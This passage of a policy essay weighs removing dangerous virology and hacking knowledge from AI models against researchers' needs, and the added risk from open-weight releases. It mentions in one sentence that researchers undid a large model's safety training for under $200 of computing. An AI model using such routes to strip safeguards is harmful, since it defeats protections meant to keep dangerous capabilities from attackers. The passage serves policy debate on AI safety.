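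Biomedical researchers can reasonably reply that they need much of the same knowledge for ordinary work. Someone testing an antiviral drug, for example, needs to know how the virus might mutate to escape it. Fable 5's safeguards already divert virology requests to a weaker model. Losing a strong model's help could slow work on treatments for common diseases that kill people every year, while the attack the safeguard is meant to prevent may never happen.

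The reply is an argument against removing the knowledge from every model. It is a weaker argument against removing it from public models, as long as vetted researchers can get it another way, such as from a restricted database or the original model. Researchers don't need the knowledge a few months before attackers to benefit from it, so they could wait for a vetting process that would be far too slow for a hospital with an intruder in its network. But a small laboratory in a country that the developer does not serve might never get approval.

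Publishing a model's weights strengthens the case for removing dangerous capabilities in any subject, because the developer can no longer restrict access. Toh and Jain add that testing the original model reveals little about the altered copies that others make. They cite researchers who undid the safety training of a model with 70 billion weights for under $200 of computing.

Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing a data filter does not take more computing power, but it also requires the missing material. Material on laboratory know-how is probably harder to collect than material on hacking. An open-weight developer worried about hacking may therefore do better to delay publication, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3, and give software maintainers a few extra weeks to finish some repairs.
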